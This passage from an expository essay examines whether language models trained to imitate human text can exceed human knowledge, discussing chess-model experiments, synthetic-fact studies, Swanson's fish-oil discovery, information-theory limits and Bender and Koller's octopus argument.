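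How a model stores what it has learned from different people also matters. *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts several possibilities. A model might estimate what kind of person is writing and then switch on that kind of person's knowledge and abilities. In that case, if asked to write as someone better than everyone it learned from, it would have no matching abilities to switch on. Or it might have one general understanding of the world, better than any individual's, and work out from it what a given person would believe and write.

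In chess, the evidence favors the view that a model draws on the same knowledge whether it imitates weak or strong players. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a single model that predicts how a player with a given rating would move. They chose positions in which it blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. Then they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting, so the model represents a threat even when it imitates a beginner who overlooks it.

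Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. On new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So a model that imitates a weak player may have most of what it needs to play well. But the target moves were ones Maia-2 already played at its highest setting, so the experiment doesn't show that Maia-2 has any chess knowledge beyond that of the best players it learned from.

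Maia-3, a newer model in the same family, would allow a direct test of Sutskever's proposal. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, gives the formula by which it represents a rating k:

e(k) = γ e(weak) + (1 − γ) e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k)/5000

Here e(weak) and e(strong) are two lists of 128 numbers the model learned in training. A rating of 1000 is 80% e(weak) and 20% e(strong), and a rating of 2500 is half of each. A user could also enter 3500, which is higher than any human rating. If the model then played better than it does at the top of its training range, and better than the best players it learned from, it would have extrapolated beyond its training data. Litman was studying where in the network the computation happens and varied the rating only from 700 to 2500, within Maia-3's training range.

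*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tests a different kind of extrapolation, using chess variants and boards qualitatively unlike those in the training data. It treats a model's ability to apply the rules in these cases as a sign that the model does more than interpolate. But a model could apply the rules correctly and still play no better than the people it learned from.

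Sutskever's argument therefore identifies a real gap in the proof, but there is little evidence that language models can exploit it. The argument depends on models generalizing well, and in their second interview, in November 2025, he and Patel discussed why humans generalize better than models do.

### Cunningham's model of imitation

Cunningham approached the same question in 2023 with a simple mathematical model in which people learn about the world and write down some of what they learn, and a computer learns from their writing. In the model, each question is a list of features, and its answer is the sum of what each feature contributes. People see the answers to some questions and infer the contributions as well as they can. The computer does the same with the answers people write, using the same assumptions about the world.

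When a model learns from only one writer, the results support the claim. If she writes down everything she has observed, the model ends up with exactly her beliefs, including the wrong ones. If she writes down only part of it, the model can be expected to do worse than she does on everything else. But it does better than she does if her answers contain random errors and she has answered each question often enough for the errors to cancel out.

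Cunningham lists five ways an imitator could beat people: it could average out noise, answer each question like a specialist, combine what different people know, start from better assumptions than people do, or use tacit knowledge, which people rely on in their judgments but can't put into words. He considers the first two enough to beat the best individual across a set of questions. The proof by Zhang and colleagues adds a condition to the first, because a language model that samples at temperature 1 reproduces the noise instead of averaging it out. The second doesn't need this condition, as the example of the lawyer and the chemist shows.

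In 2023 Cunningham found little evidence that imitation produces superhuman performance, partly because many tests treat human answers as the truth, so a model that surpassed people would appear wrong. The 2024 chess results support his argument about noise but don't test the other four mechanisms.

Cunningham's case for tacit knowledge relies on training that goes beyond imitating text. People can often recognize a persuasive argument or a good summary that they couldn't have written. A model that learned to predict their judgments could search for text they would rate highly. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time. He doubts the comparison was fair, because the people who wrote the summaries may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards.

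A model can combine what different people know from their writing alone. Suppose two guests know that a hotel room with breakfast and a sea view costs 100 euros. One also knows that the room costs 90 without breakfast, and the other knows that it costs 70 without the view. If the charges add up, the room with neither costs 90 + 70 − 100 = 60. Neither guest has enough information to work this out, but a model that has learned from both does. Cunningham gives an example with the same algebra, and in his model a computer that learns from two such people outperforms both.

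The advantage disappears if the guests also write about prices they don't know. Cunningham conjectures that if two people wrote down answers to every possible question, including guesses, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each guest even on the rooms whose prices that guest had seen.

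## The claim that a model cannot go past what all writers together know

Some people accept that a model can outdo any single writer but doubt that it can add anything to what writers collectively know. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe language models as a cultural technology like writing, print or internet search, which gives people access to what others have worked out. They distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge whether or not it is true, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Someone innovates, for example, when they try something, get a surprising result and change their mind. The three think that progress needs both, and that language models only imitate. A model may still speed up innovation by helping people find what others know.

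Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, later developed the idea with three colleagues from other fields. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), they add markets, bureaucracies and elections to the comparison, and write that without innovation "there would be no point to imitation". One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, calls the position "Gopnikism" and, in his own summary (Shalizi, 2025), describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". He and Henry Farrell still held the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

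The comparison with a library supports a limit at pooled knowledge, because a catalog can find only what somebody has put on the shelves. The comparison with a market doesn't support that limit, because a price reflects more than any one trader knows. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, for example, the price goes up, and a café owner who has never heard of the frost buys less coffee. Farrell and colleagues write that such summaries go beyond what individual people know, and they suggest that large models might reveal connections between fields that no particular human can see. But they deny that a model can act on the world, build a new picture of it and revise that picture as evidence comes in, as a person does. They also expect models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data or entirely new.

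### Coffee cups and blickets

Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction by asking people and models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. In one, somebody has to hold a cup of hot coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The choices are a coffee lid, which goes with sleeves but doesn't help; a plant pot, which could hold the cup; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object 85% of the time, and the 30 adults 96%. When asked which object goes best with the usual tool, both groups mostly chose objects like the lid. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, did almost as well as people on that question. They did much worse at finding a substitute, where they again chose objects like the lid. Yiu and colleagues give no percentages for the models.

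This result can't support a limit at pooled knowledge, because nearly every adult knows the answer. The models lacked it, so they were well below that limit. Perhaps people rarely write down that a plant pot can be used to hold hot coffee, or perhaps the training text included it and the models failed to learn it.

The other experiment comes closer. The researchers built a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine freely worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then gave several language models a written description of the children's trials, with the colors of the blocks and what the machine did each time, and asked whether, for example, the red block was a blicket. The models did poorly, and in some cases they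 cited the researchers' own earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

Nobody had written down which blocks would work on this machine, so a model that answers correctly has drawn a conclusion, though a very small one, that no writer had drawn. The failures are therefore evidence for the claim. But they come from GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, and a limit that follows from imitation itself should also hold for every later model that learns by imitation. Yiu and colleagues include "(yet)" in their title and conclude only that machines "may need" more than large amounts of language and images.

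### What somebody has stated and what follows from it

A more influential argument for the limit involves no experiment. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 episode of his podcast, Patel asked Amodei why language models had memorized nearly everything people have written but hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure.

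Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, makes a similar observation in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He was top of the class at school, but was shocked to find as a doctoral student that he couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book, apart from useless variations. He thinks current training produces the same kind of student, or "a country of yes-men on servers". In his view, models have produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, and mostly fill in gaps between things humans already know.

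Patel's example has a real counterpart that predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. He had found 25 articles that together showed how dietary fish oil changes the blood, and 34 others on how similar changes might ease Raynaud's. Neither group referred to the other, and nobody had published the conclusion. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone. The most promising pairs are those that never cite each other and that no third article cites together, because then probably nobody has read both.

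DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the idea on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave fish oil to some patients and olive oil to the others, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which. Swanson quotes their conclusion that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the attacks. The trial was small, but it supported a hypothesis that Swanson had reached by reading alone.

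The pooled-knowledge ceiling is a claim about everything that at least one writer has stated. It leaves out what follows from combining those statements. In 1985 the link between fish oil and Raynaud's followed from published statements, but no writer had stated it. Swanson did so in 1986, so a language model that mentions the link today may have learned it from text about Swanson.

A limit set by the consequences of what is in print would be much higher, and in some fields it would hardly be a limit. Mathematicians have published their axioms, so every theorem those axioms imply follows from what is in print, including theorems nobody has proved. Such a limit would not have ruled out any of the mathematical discoveries that AI systems made in 2026. In medicine the consequences are less certain, because combining two findings usually gives only a reason to run a trial.

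Even the gap-filling that Wolf describes goes past what all writers together know. If people have published melting points only for alloys with 10% and 20% tin, and a model correctly estimates the melting point at 15%, it has given a number that nobody had stated.

### Reaching the union by following the right writer

To exceed the union, a model must first get close to it, which requires following the right writer on each question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right on 95% of the questions in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. As with the lawyer and the chemist, a model that samples at temperature 1 mostly gives the specialist's answer, so in each field it is right 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5% of the time. If each writer always gives the same answer to the same question, and their mistakes are independent, the results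 are as follows.

| Who answers | Law | Cryptography | Both fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Cryptographer | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Model near temperature zero | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| At least one writer is right | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The model beats both writers by 26 points overall, yet at temperature 1 it is worse than the specialist in each field. Near temperature zero it always gives the specialist's answer, so it matches the specialist. The union, in the bottom row, is higher because the cryptographer is right on 30% of the 5% of legal questions that the lawyer gets wrong. To gain those last 1.5 points, the model would have to identify the legal questions that the cryptographer understands better. It could do so if, for example, those questions were all about encrypted phones and the cryptographer had written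 most of the text on that subject.

Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and give a condition for it in the case of two writers, a and b, and a model that samples at temperature 1. Their proof starts from the gap between the model's average score and writer a's:

R(model) − R(a) = E[ g(b|x) · (r_b(x) − r_a(x)) ]

Here r_a(x) and r_b(x) are the writers' scores on question x, g(b|x) is the probability that b is the writer, and E means the average over all test questions. In the example, with the lawyer as a, the term is 0.1 × (−0.65) on legal questions and 0.9 × 0.65 on cryptographic ones, which averages 0.26, the 26-point gap. The model beats both writers only if this quantity and the matching one for b are both positive. Adding the two gives the condition that Abreu and colleagues state as a theorem:

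E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0

In words, people must on the whole write more about the questions they answer better than the other writer does. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose writer a is right 90% of the time on everything, b is right 60% of the time on everything, and a writes 80% of the text. The quantity is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is positive, but the model is right only 84% of the time, less often than a. For the model to be right more often than both writers, each writer must be better than the other at something.

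### An invented world with a hundred unreliable sources

Real text is poorly suited to testing this because nobody can list what each author knows, so Abreu and colleagues invented a world. They took a network of about 54,500 facts with the structure of Wikidata, a public database, and had a small OpenAI model replace the roughly 25,000 people, places and things in it with invented ones. For instance, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. The researchers then created artificial sources, gave each a mix of true and false claims, and generated paragraphs from each source's claims. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

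In one experiment, all the sources wrote about everything, and each was right about only 20% of the facts. With 100 such sources, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source. This is an extreme form of the voting effect from the chess experiments. About 20 of the 100 sources give the right answer to any given question, and the other 80 spread their mistakes across so many names that no wrong answer gets 20 votes.

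The result is impressive, but it doesn't take the model past the union. The chance that all 100 sources are wrong about a given fact is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion, so practically every fact in this world is known to at least one source. A model that had reached the union would have scored 100%. Real people are also more likely than these sources to share the same mistakes.

Abreu and colleagues designed the next experiment with shared misconceptions in mind. They divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each source its own areas of expertise, with overall knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts. A setting α controlled how closely sources kept to what they knew. At α = 0, a source would write about everything equally, and at α = 1, it would write a fact with a probability equal to its accuracy on that subject. They tried values from 0.8 to 1. The model's accuracy rose with α, and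 with enough sources it was almost perfect at both levels of knowledge.

A rough calculation shows why it matters so much that sources keep to their subjects. Suppose each source is always right about 1% of the facts and always wrong about the rest. At α = 0.8, it writes about every fact it is right about and a fifth of those it is wrong about, so only about 5% of what it writes is true. At α = 0.99 about half is true, and at α = 1 all of it is. If the false statements are scattered, 5% may be enough to make the true answer the most common one. If everybody outside a subject repeats the same misconception, the true answer is the most common only when α is above about 0.99, or above about 0.89 if sources know 10% of the facts. How close a real model gets to the union on a subject therefore depends a good deal on how much non-experts write about it, and a model would probably do better on the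 chemistry of rare earths than on dieting.

### Answers that no single writer could give

The last experiment tested whether a model can go past what all its sources together know. Each source now knew a single subject and made no mistakes. Some questions required two facts from different subjects, such as "What is the award received by the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis?" One source knew who the screenwriter was, another knew which award that person had received, and no source knew both. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, a version of Llama with a billion weights, on paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-step facts, each within one source's subject, to teach it the form of the questions.

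The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that crossed subjects. Always naming the most common answer of the right type, which requires no reasoning, gets about 20%. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%, while rewording the two-step facts made no difference.

The improvement over the shortcut is modest, but no source could have answered these questions, so the strict claim about the union is false even for a small model trained only to predict text. The model still does surprisingly badly on these questions, given that it recalls both facts nearly every time. Abreu and colleagues report that larger models did little better in their preliminary tests, and they cite earlier work in which the share of such failures did not shrink as models grew.

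They offer a simple account of when a model should learn to combine facts at all. It could memorize every two-step answer, which takes one entry per example. Or it could store the single facts and look up one after the other, which takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed cost for the procedure. A learner that prefers the simplest solution will switch to looking things up when

number of two-step examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of the procedure

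The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the condition held unless the procedure was very complex. But the model combined facts only some of the time, which suggests that the preference for simple solutions is weaker in real networks than in the theory.

Letting the model write down the screenwriter's name before giving the award helped far more, raising its accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is one that some source could have answered. By writing out its reasoning, a model can thus reach the consequences through steps that are each in the union. Chatbots now do this routinely, so a limit on what a model can combine without writing out the steps is weak evidence of what it can work out when it does write them.

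### Why reading everything did not lead to discoveries

If models can combine facts, Patel's question becomes harder to answer. Amodei admitted he didn't really have an answer. He thought models already made the kinds of connections an ordinary person makes, and that discovery takes both knowledge and a fairly high level of skill. In biology, where knowing many things matters more than finding a formula, he believed models had the knowledge and were "on the cusp" of being able to put it together. The Llama experiment fits his view, since that model had nearly all the facts but mostly failed to combine them.

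The economist Tyler Cowen had a different answer in 2023, which he recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025): "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 he was less sure, and he reported that Patel had still heard no good answers.

The essayist Gwern gives a more developed version of Cowen's answer in *LLM Daydreaming*. People keep thinking when they have no task, and sometimes they notice a connection between two memories that seemed unrelated. A language model computes only when prompted, and the prompt is usually about something else. Gwern proposes a program that would repeatedly draw two facts at random, have a model look for a connection, and use a second prompt to rate the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program would add the good ideas to the pool it draws from, so that later draws could build on them.

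The arithmetic supports Gwern. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a billion leads to a useful hypothesis, 500 pairs do, but somebody picking at random will examine a billion pairs, on average, to find each one. Knowing all the facts isn't enough to identify the useful pairs. Patel's moderately intelligent person might not notice them either, and we can't check because nobody has memorized that much. Doctors had access to both of the literatures that Swanson connected, but they didn't make the connection until he went looking for it.

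A computer can do part of the searching. In *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013) recovered the fish-oil link semi-automatically from statements that software had extracted from biomedical articles. They knew what they were looking for, which makes the search much easier.

Gwern raises two weak points in his own proposal. He guesses that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, for an occasional insight. Also, if a model rates its own ideas, the search will tend to find the ones it overrates, and he wonders whether the ideas would need outside review. For Swanson's hypothesis, that review was a clinical trial. Gwern also suggests a separate explanation, that a model's weights don't change while people use it, and he knows of no person with that kind of amnesia who has produced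 a major new idea.

These replies all assume that discoveries come from combining known things. Wolf doubts that the most important ones do. His example of a breakthrough is Copernicus, who contradicted what nearly everybody had written, and he argues that science needs someone who asks "What if everyone is wrong about this?" Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that models try to predict the most likely thing, while great discoveries and works of art are usually the most interesting thing.

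Copernicus is an awkward example for a claim about pooled knowledge because the idea that the Earth goes around the Sun was already in the union. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed it some 1,800 years earlier. A model trained on the books of 1500 could have learned the idea, but would have given it a tiny probability and practically never produced it at a low temperature. A user could make it more likely to appear by asking for the strongest case against the accepted view, but the model would still need some basis for choosing it over the other eccentric ideas in the union, most of which are wrong.

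Wolf's other main example is CRISPR. Biologists first described these repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, and showed in 2007 that they are part of an immune system. Five years later, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using that system to edit genes. That looks more like Swanson's kind of discovery, in which somebody connects a known mechanism with a known need, although it took experiments to show that it works. If this counts as a paradigm shift, then at least some paradigm shifts follow from what people have already written.

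Wolf expects that a model will soon find a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but says this would not change his mind. He says the same of move 37, AlphaGo's famously surprising move in its match against Lee Sedol, because the rules of Go had already set the question. He thinks a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go. His claim is now that models will answer questions but not find new ones worth asking. This is narrower than the claim that a model can add nothing to what people know, since a new proof adds something. Abreu and colleagues don't address the narrower claim, and mention "skill discovery" only as something that their framework leaves out.

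Wolf proposes taking a recent discovery that is missing from a model's training data and testing whether the model starts to generate the right questions. He considers this difficult because most models are trained on nearly everything available. Developers could avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a certain date. If a model trained on nothing written after 1985 suggested fish oil for Raynaud's, the idea could not have come from Swanson. If nobody had prompted it about either subject, it would also have found the question by itself.

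## The claim that text itself limits what can be learned

According to the text-inference ceiling, a model that learns by predicting text can learn whatever the text gives evidence for, and nothing else. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1985 could in principle have linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, because medical articles of the time contained evidence for the link. No model could have worked out Julius Caesar's blood type from the same text, because nobody ever tested his blood and his blood type didn't affect what any Roman wrote.

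The limit follows from Bayes' rule. If a learner reads some text and compares two possible worlds, A and B, then

P(A|text) / P(B|text) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(text|A) / P(text|B))

The left side is the odds on A after reading, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction compares how likely each world was to produce this text. If both worlds would have produced the same text, that fraction equals one and the odds don't change. A learner that knows how common each blood type is in Italy would still make the same guess for Caesar as for his cook, however intelligent it is.

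Text can also settle a question that no writer has answered. Suppose nobody recorded the order of three stations on a railway line. One passenger's letter mentions a ten-minute ride from Ashby to Colne, another a fifteen-minute ride from Colne to Dunmore, and a third a twenty-five-minute ride from Ashby to Dunmore. If the trains run at a steady speed, Colne must be between the other two.

People who learn only from text face this limit too, so the limit need not be near human level. Some serious thinkers argue that most of what happens in the world leaves traces in text, which would make the limit very high. Others argue that text leaves out something every child learns in other ways, which would make it low.

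### Predicting what the writer never had to work out

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that the limit is high, and one of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes before the primes themselves. To take a small case, suppose an entry reads "2021, 43, 47", and the predictor has learned that both primes have two digits and that the smaller comes first. After 2021, it can narrow the next number down to 23, 29, 31, 37, 41 or 43, since a smaller prime would need a three-digit partner and a larger one would not be the smaller of the two. If it gives each of the six the same probability, its loss is ln 6, or about 1.79 (treating each number as a single token). If it tries dividing 2021 by each of them, it finds 43, and the loss falls to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for factoring, even though the person who wrote the page may not know how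 to factor.

The same thing happens without arithmetic when people write down what happened. For example, a doctor copies a blood result that the predictor has to infer. Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories whose outcome perhaps nobody was smart enough to foresee.

Fiction can also have this structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sutskever's remark that a model which can predict the murderer's name in a mystery novel must have worked out who did it. The novelist may simply have picked the murderer first and written the clues afterwards.

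They built a small version of this situation. A program generated sequences of eight symbols, using a different table for each sequence that listed how likely each symbol was to follow each other symbol. The model was given the table with the entries for some symbols missing, and had to predict the sequence. It learned to look up the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from what had followed those symbols so far. The program never estimated anything, because it had the whole table. A model can therefore learn a method of inference that the source of its data didn't use.

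Yudkowsky concludes that a language model's task is harder than being an actual human. In a later comment, he says he was responding to the specific argument that we shouldn't expect models to learn abilities people lack, because imitating people doesn't require them. The primes example answers that argument well, but it doesn't show that any real model will learn such abilities.

### Why a harder task may not produce a better model

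One reader makes this objection by arguing that the difficulty of predicting winning lottery numbers tells us very little about the people who try hard to do it. The reader adds that brains also predict what their senses will report, and that perfectly predicting the activity of a human retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Neither task has an upper limit, so in this reader's view we can compare people and models only by what each does with limited resources. Another reader replies that the training still differs, because developers modify a model whenever it predicts badly and nobody performs brain surgery on a person who does. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much the modifications can improve a model.

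One obstacle is that rare passages hardly affect the average loss. Suppose a training set of ten trillion tokens contains 100,000 places where the ability to factor would reduce the loss by 2. This would reduce the average loss by 0.00000002. Predicting commas slightly better might reduce the loss by 0.01 on one token in a hundred, which would reduce the average by 0.0001, or 5,000 times as much. A network with limited weights and limited training will learn about commas first and may never learn to factor. The obstacle is smaller for abilities that help with many kinds of text. Inferring a cause from its effects is useful in medical notes, detective novels and bug reports, so the gains add up.

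Training can even penalize a clever method. A hash function turns text into a string of random-looking characters. The string is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Some web pages list a hash followed by the text it came from. One reader of Yudkowsky's post points out that a program could easily write such a page by privately choosing a phrase, computing its hash, and printing the hash before the phrase. A next-token predictor that used this method would do badly in training. If there are 64 possible characters, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16, on each character of the hash. A model that privately chooses a phrase and gives a probability of 0.99 to the first character of that phrase's hash will be right about one time in 64, so its average loss on that character is about 8.6. Training therefore favors a model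 that writes random characters followed by unrelated text.

Another reader objected that even a tiny increase in the probability of the correct hash should matter. It does in principle, but the reply was that training would eliminate a method with such a low success rate long before it became useful.

The other obstacle is that some inferences take too much computation, so text can determine an answer that no feasible model will ever find. Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a row of 32 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule, known as rule 30, updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. They hid some of the cells at the start of the row and trained models to predict the row after four updates. The models could reach the lowest possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. We would expect this if a model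 had to try every possibility, because ten hidden cells have 1,024 possible settings and thirty have about a billion. Factoring the product of two very large primes also takes too much computation.

### What information theory rules out

Some loss remains even with unlimited computation. The lowest average loss a predictor can reach from the preceding text alone is the conditional entropy of the next token. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain description have elevated ammonia. The best prediction gives "elevated" a probability of 0.8, and its average loss is 0.50. Only more information about the patient can reduce this loss. A doctor with the same description and no lab result yet could not predict any better.

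A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to prove the popular claim that a model can't know more than the people who wrote its training text. If X depends on W, and somebody produces Y using only X, then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Here I(X;W) is the mutual information between X and W, which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If W is the world, X the training text and Y the trained model, the model can't contain more information about the world than the text does.

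But the text can contain more than any of its writers knows. Suppose two people in different towns each toss a coin and write down the result. Neither has any information about whether the two coins match, but anyone who reads both notes knows for certain. The text contains one bit of information about the match, so a model can learn the answer from it without violating the inequality. The theorem is a mathematical form of the text-inference ceiling, and it doesn't support the three lower ceilings.

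The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to draw a conclusion. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess without any human games. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training method both have short descriptions, and in classical information theory a deterministic computation can't add information to what it starts with, so by that standard AlphaZero learned next to nothing. Since the theory is compatible with AlphaZero's superhuman play, it can't rule out that a model trained on medical text could become superhuman at medicine.

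Finzi and colleagues therefore propose measures that depend on how much computation is available. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, they pick the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program and the second is its expected loss on the data, both in bits. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, which measures how much structure an observer can extract in the time allowed. Time-bounded entropy is that program's expected loss, which measures the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

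Computer-generated random numbers show why the time limit matters. A good generator can stretch 256 random bits into a million bits that look random. An observer with unlimited time could recognize the generator and find only 256 bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer restricted to practical algorithms (those whose running time grows only as a power of the input's length) would find close to a million bits of randomness and almost no structure. Their proof relies on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. In practice, the text-inference ceiling therefore depends on the computation available for training and running the model, as well as on the text.

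It also depends on the order of the text. For a reader with unlimited computation, the total loss on two primes and their product is the same whichever comes first. A reader who can multiply but not factor has to guess the primes if they come first, but can then calculate the product. If the product comes first, this reader has to guess a random-looking number and then guess the primes.

Finzi and colleagues trained two models on chess games from Lichess, with the data in different orders. One model was trained on the moves of each game followed by the final position, which can be found by playing through the moves. The other was trained on the final position followed by the moves, so it had to work out how the game might have reached that position. This second model had a higher loss, but by their estimate it had also extracted more structure. After further training, it solved chess puzzles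 about as well as the first model and was significantly better at judging which side was ahead. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a harder prediction task can teach a model more, since both models learned from the same games. The experiment doesn't compare either model with the people who played the games. Finzi and colleagues also caution that the extracted structure, which epiplexity measures, may be irrelevant to a given task.

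### The octopus and the coconut

The best-known argument for a low limit is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They distinguish form (marks on a page or sounds) from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Because speakers communicate about things outside language, Bender and Koller conclude that form alone cannot teach a system what language means.

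In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and gets very good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same problem.

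They think that more text wouldn't help. The octopus still won't be able to pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, however long it listens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the view behind this, that a system's words are not connected to reality and have meaning only for somebody else who interprets them.

The words "left" and "right" are perhaps the clearest example of what text leaves out. In a mirror image of our world, everything would be reversed, including the print in books, and people would use "left" for the side we call right. Their books would contain the same sequences of tokens as ours. A model that had learned everything it could from those tokens would know that most people write with their right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left. But unlike most schoolchildren, it couldn't tell which side of a photograph is the left. The text-inference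 ceiling is clearly below human level here, although a single labeled photograph would fix the problem.

Bender and Koller propose other tests with the same structure. In one, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabeled photos, then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. In another, a model is trained on Java programs without any inputs or outputs, then asked to run a program. They admit that these tests are unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need, and say that this is the point. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photos or other information about the world.

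This is a strong argument about connecting words to objects, but a weaker one about the quality of written answers. To tell A to tie a sharp stick to a longer one, the octopus would have to know how sticks, ropes and bears behave, but it wouldn't have to recognize any of them. Two islanders' messages may contain very little about that, while the internet contains a great deal, written by hunters, engineers and people who survived bear attacks. Bender and Koller are right that the quantity of text doesn't matter if it is all small talk, but its content matters a lot.

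They also discuss translation programs that researchers had begun to train on separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If it doesn't, their argument would not limit how well a model without understanding could translate. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), found no definitive reason to think either that models trained this way could achieve understanding or that they never could.

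Bender and Koller's Java example also has an exception, because programmers often include short tests in their code, such as a line that sets x to 3 and another that checks that x equals 3. Most of these checks are correct, so a model could learn from them what the code does. Bender and Koller reply that the model would first need to be able to recognize and interpret such tests.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked how much a learner could learn from such checks. Unlike a learner that only reads code, theirs can ask whether any two expressions have the same value at a given place in a program, and it always gets the correct answer. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, this is enough to work out which expressions are equivalent. For each expression, the learner goes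 through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value. It arrives at 4 for both 2+2 and 1+3, so the two are equivalent.

The method can fail if an expression's value depends on the context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that are identical except for a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner asks about 10, 500 and 1,000 and is told that each is less than M. M could be infinite, and the check would always succeed, or it could be 1,001, and the check would fail for every n from 1,001 up. More questions don't help, because any finite set of answers that fits an infinite M also fits some finite M. The learner therefore can't represent the check correctly for every n.

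Here too, the learner can't tell two possible worlds apart, and a human programmer limited to the same questions couldn't either. The proof also requires the learner to be right every time, for numbers of any size. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can learn what it needs in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. Their theorem shows that some meanings can't be fully recovered from this kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that models must fall below human level.

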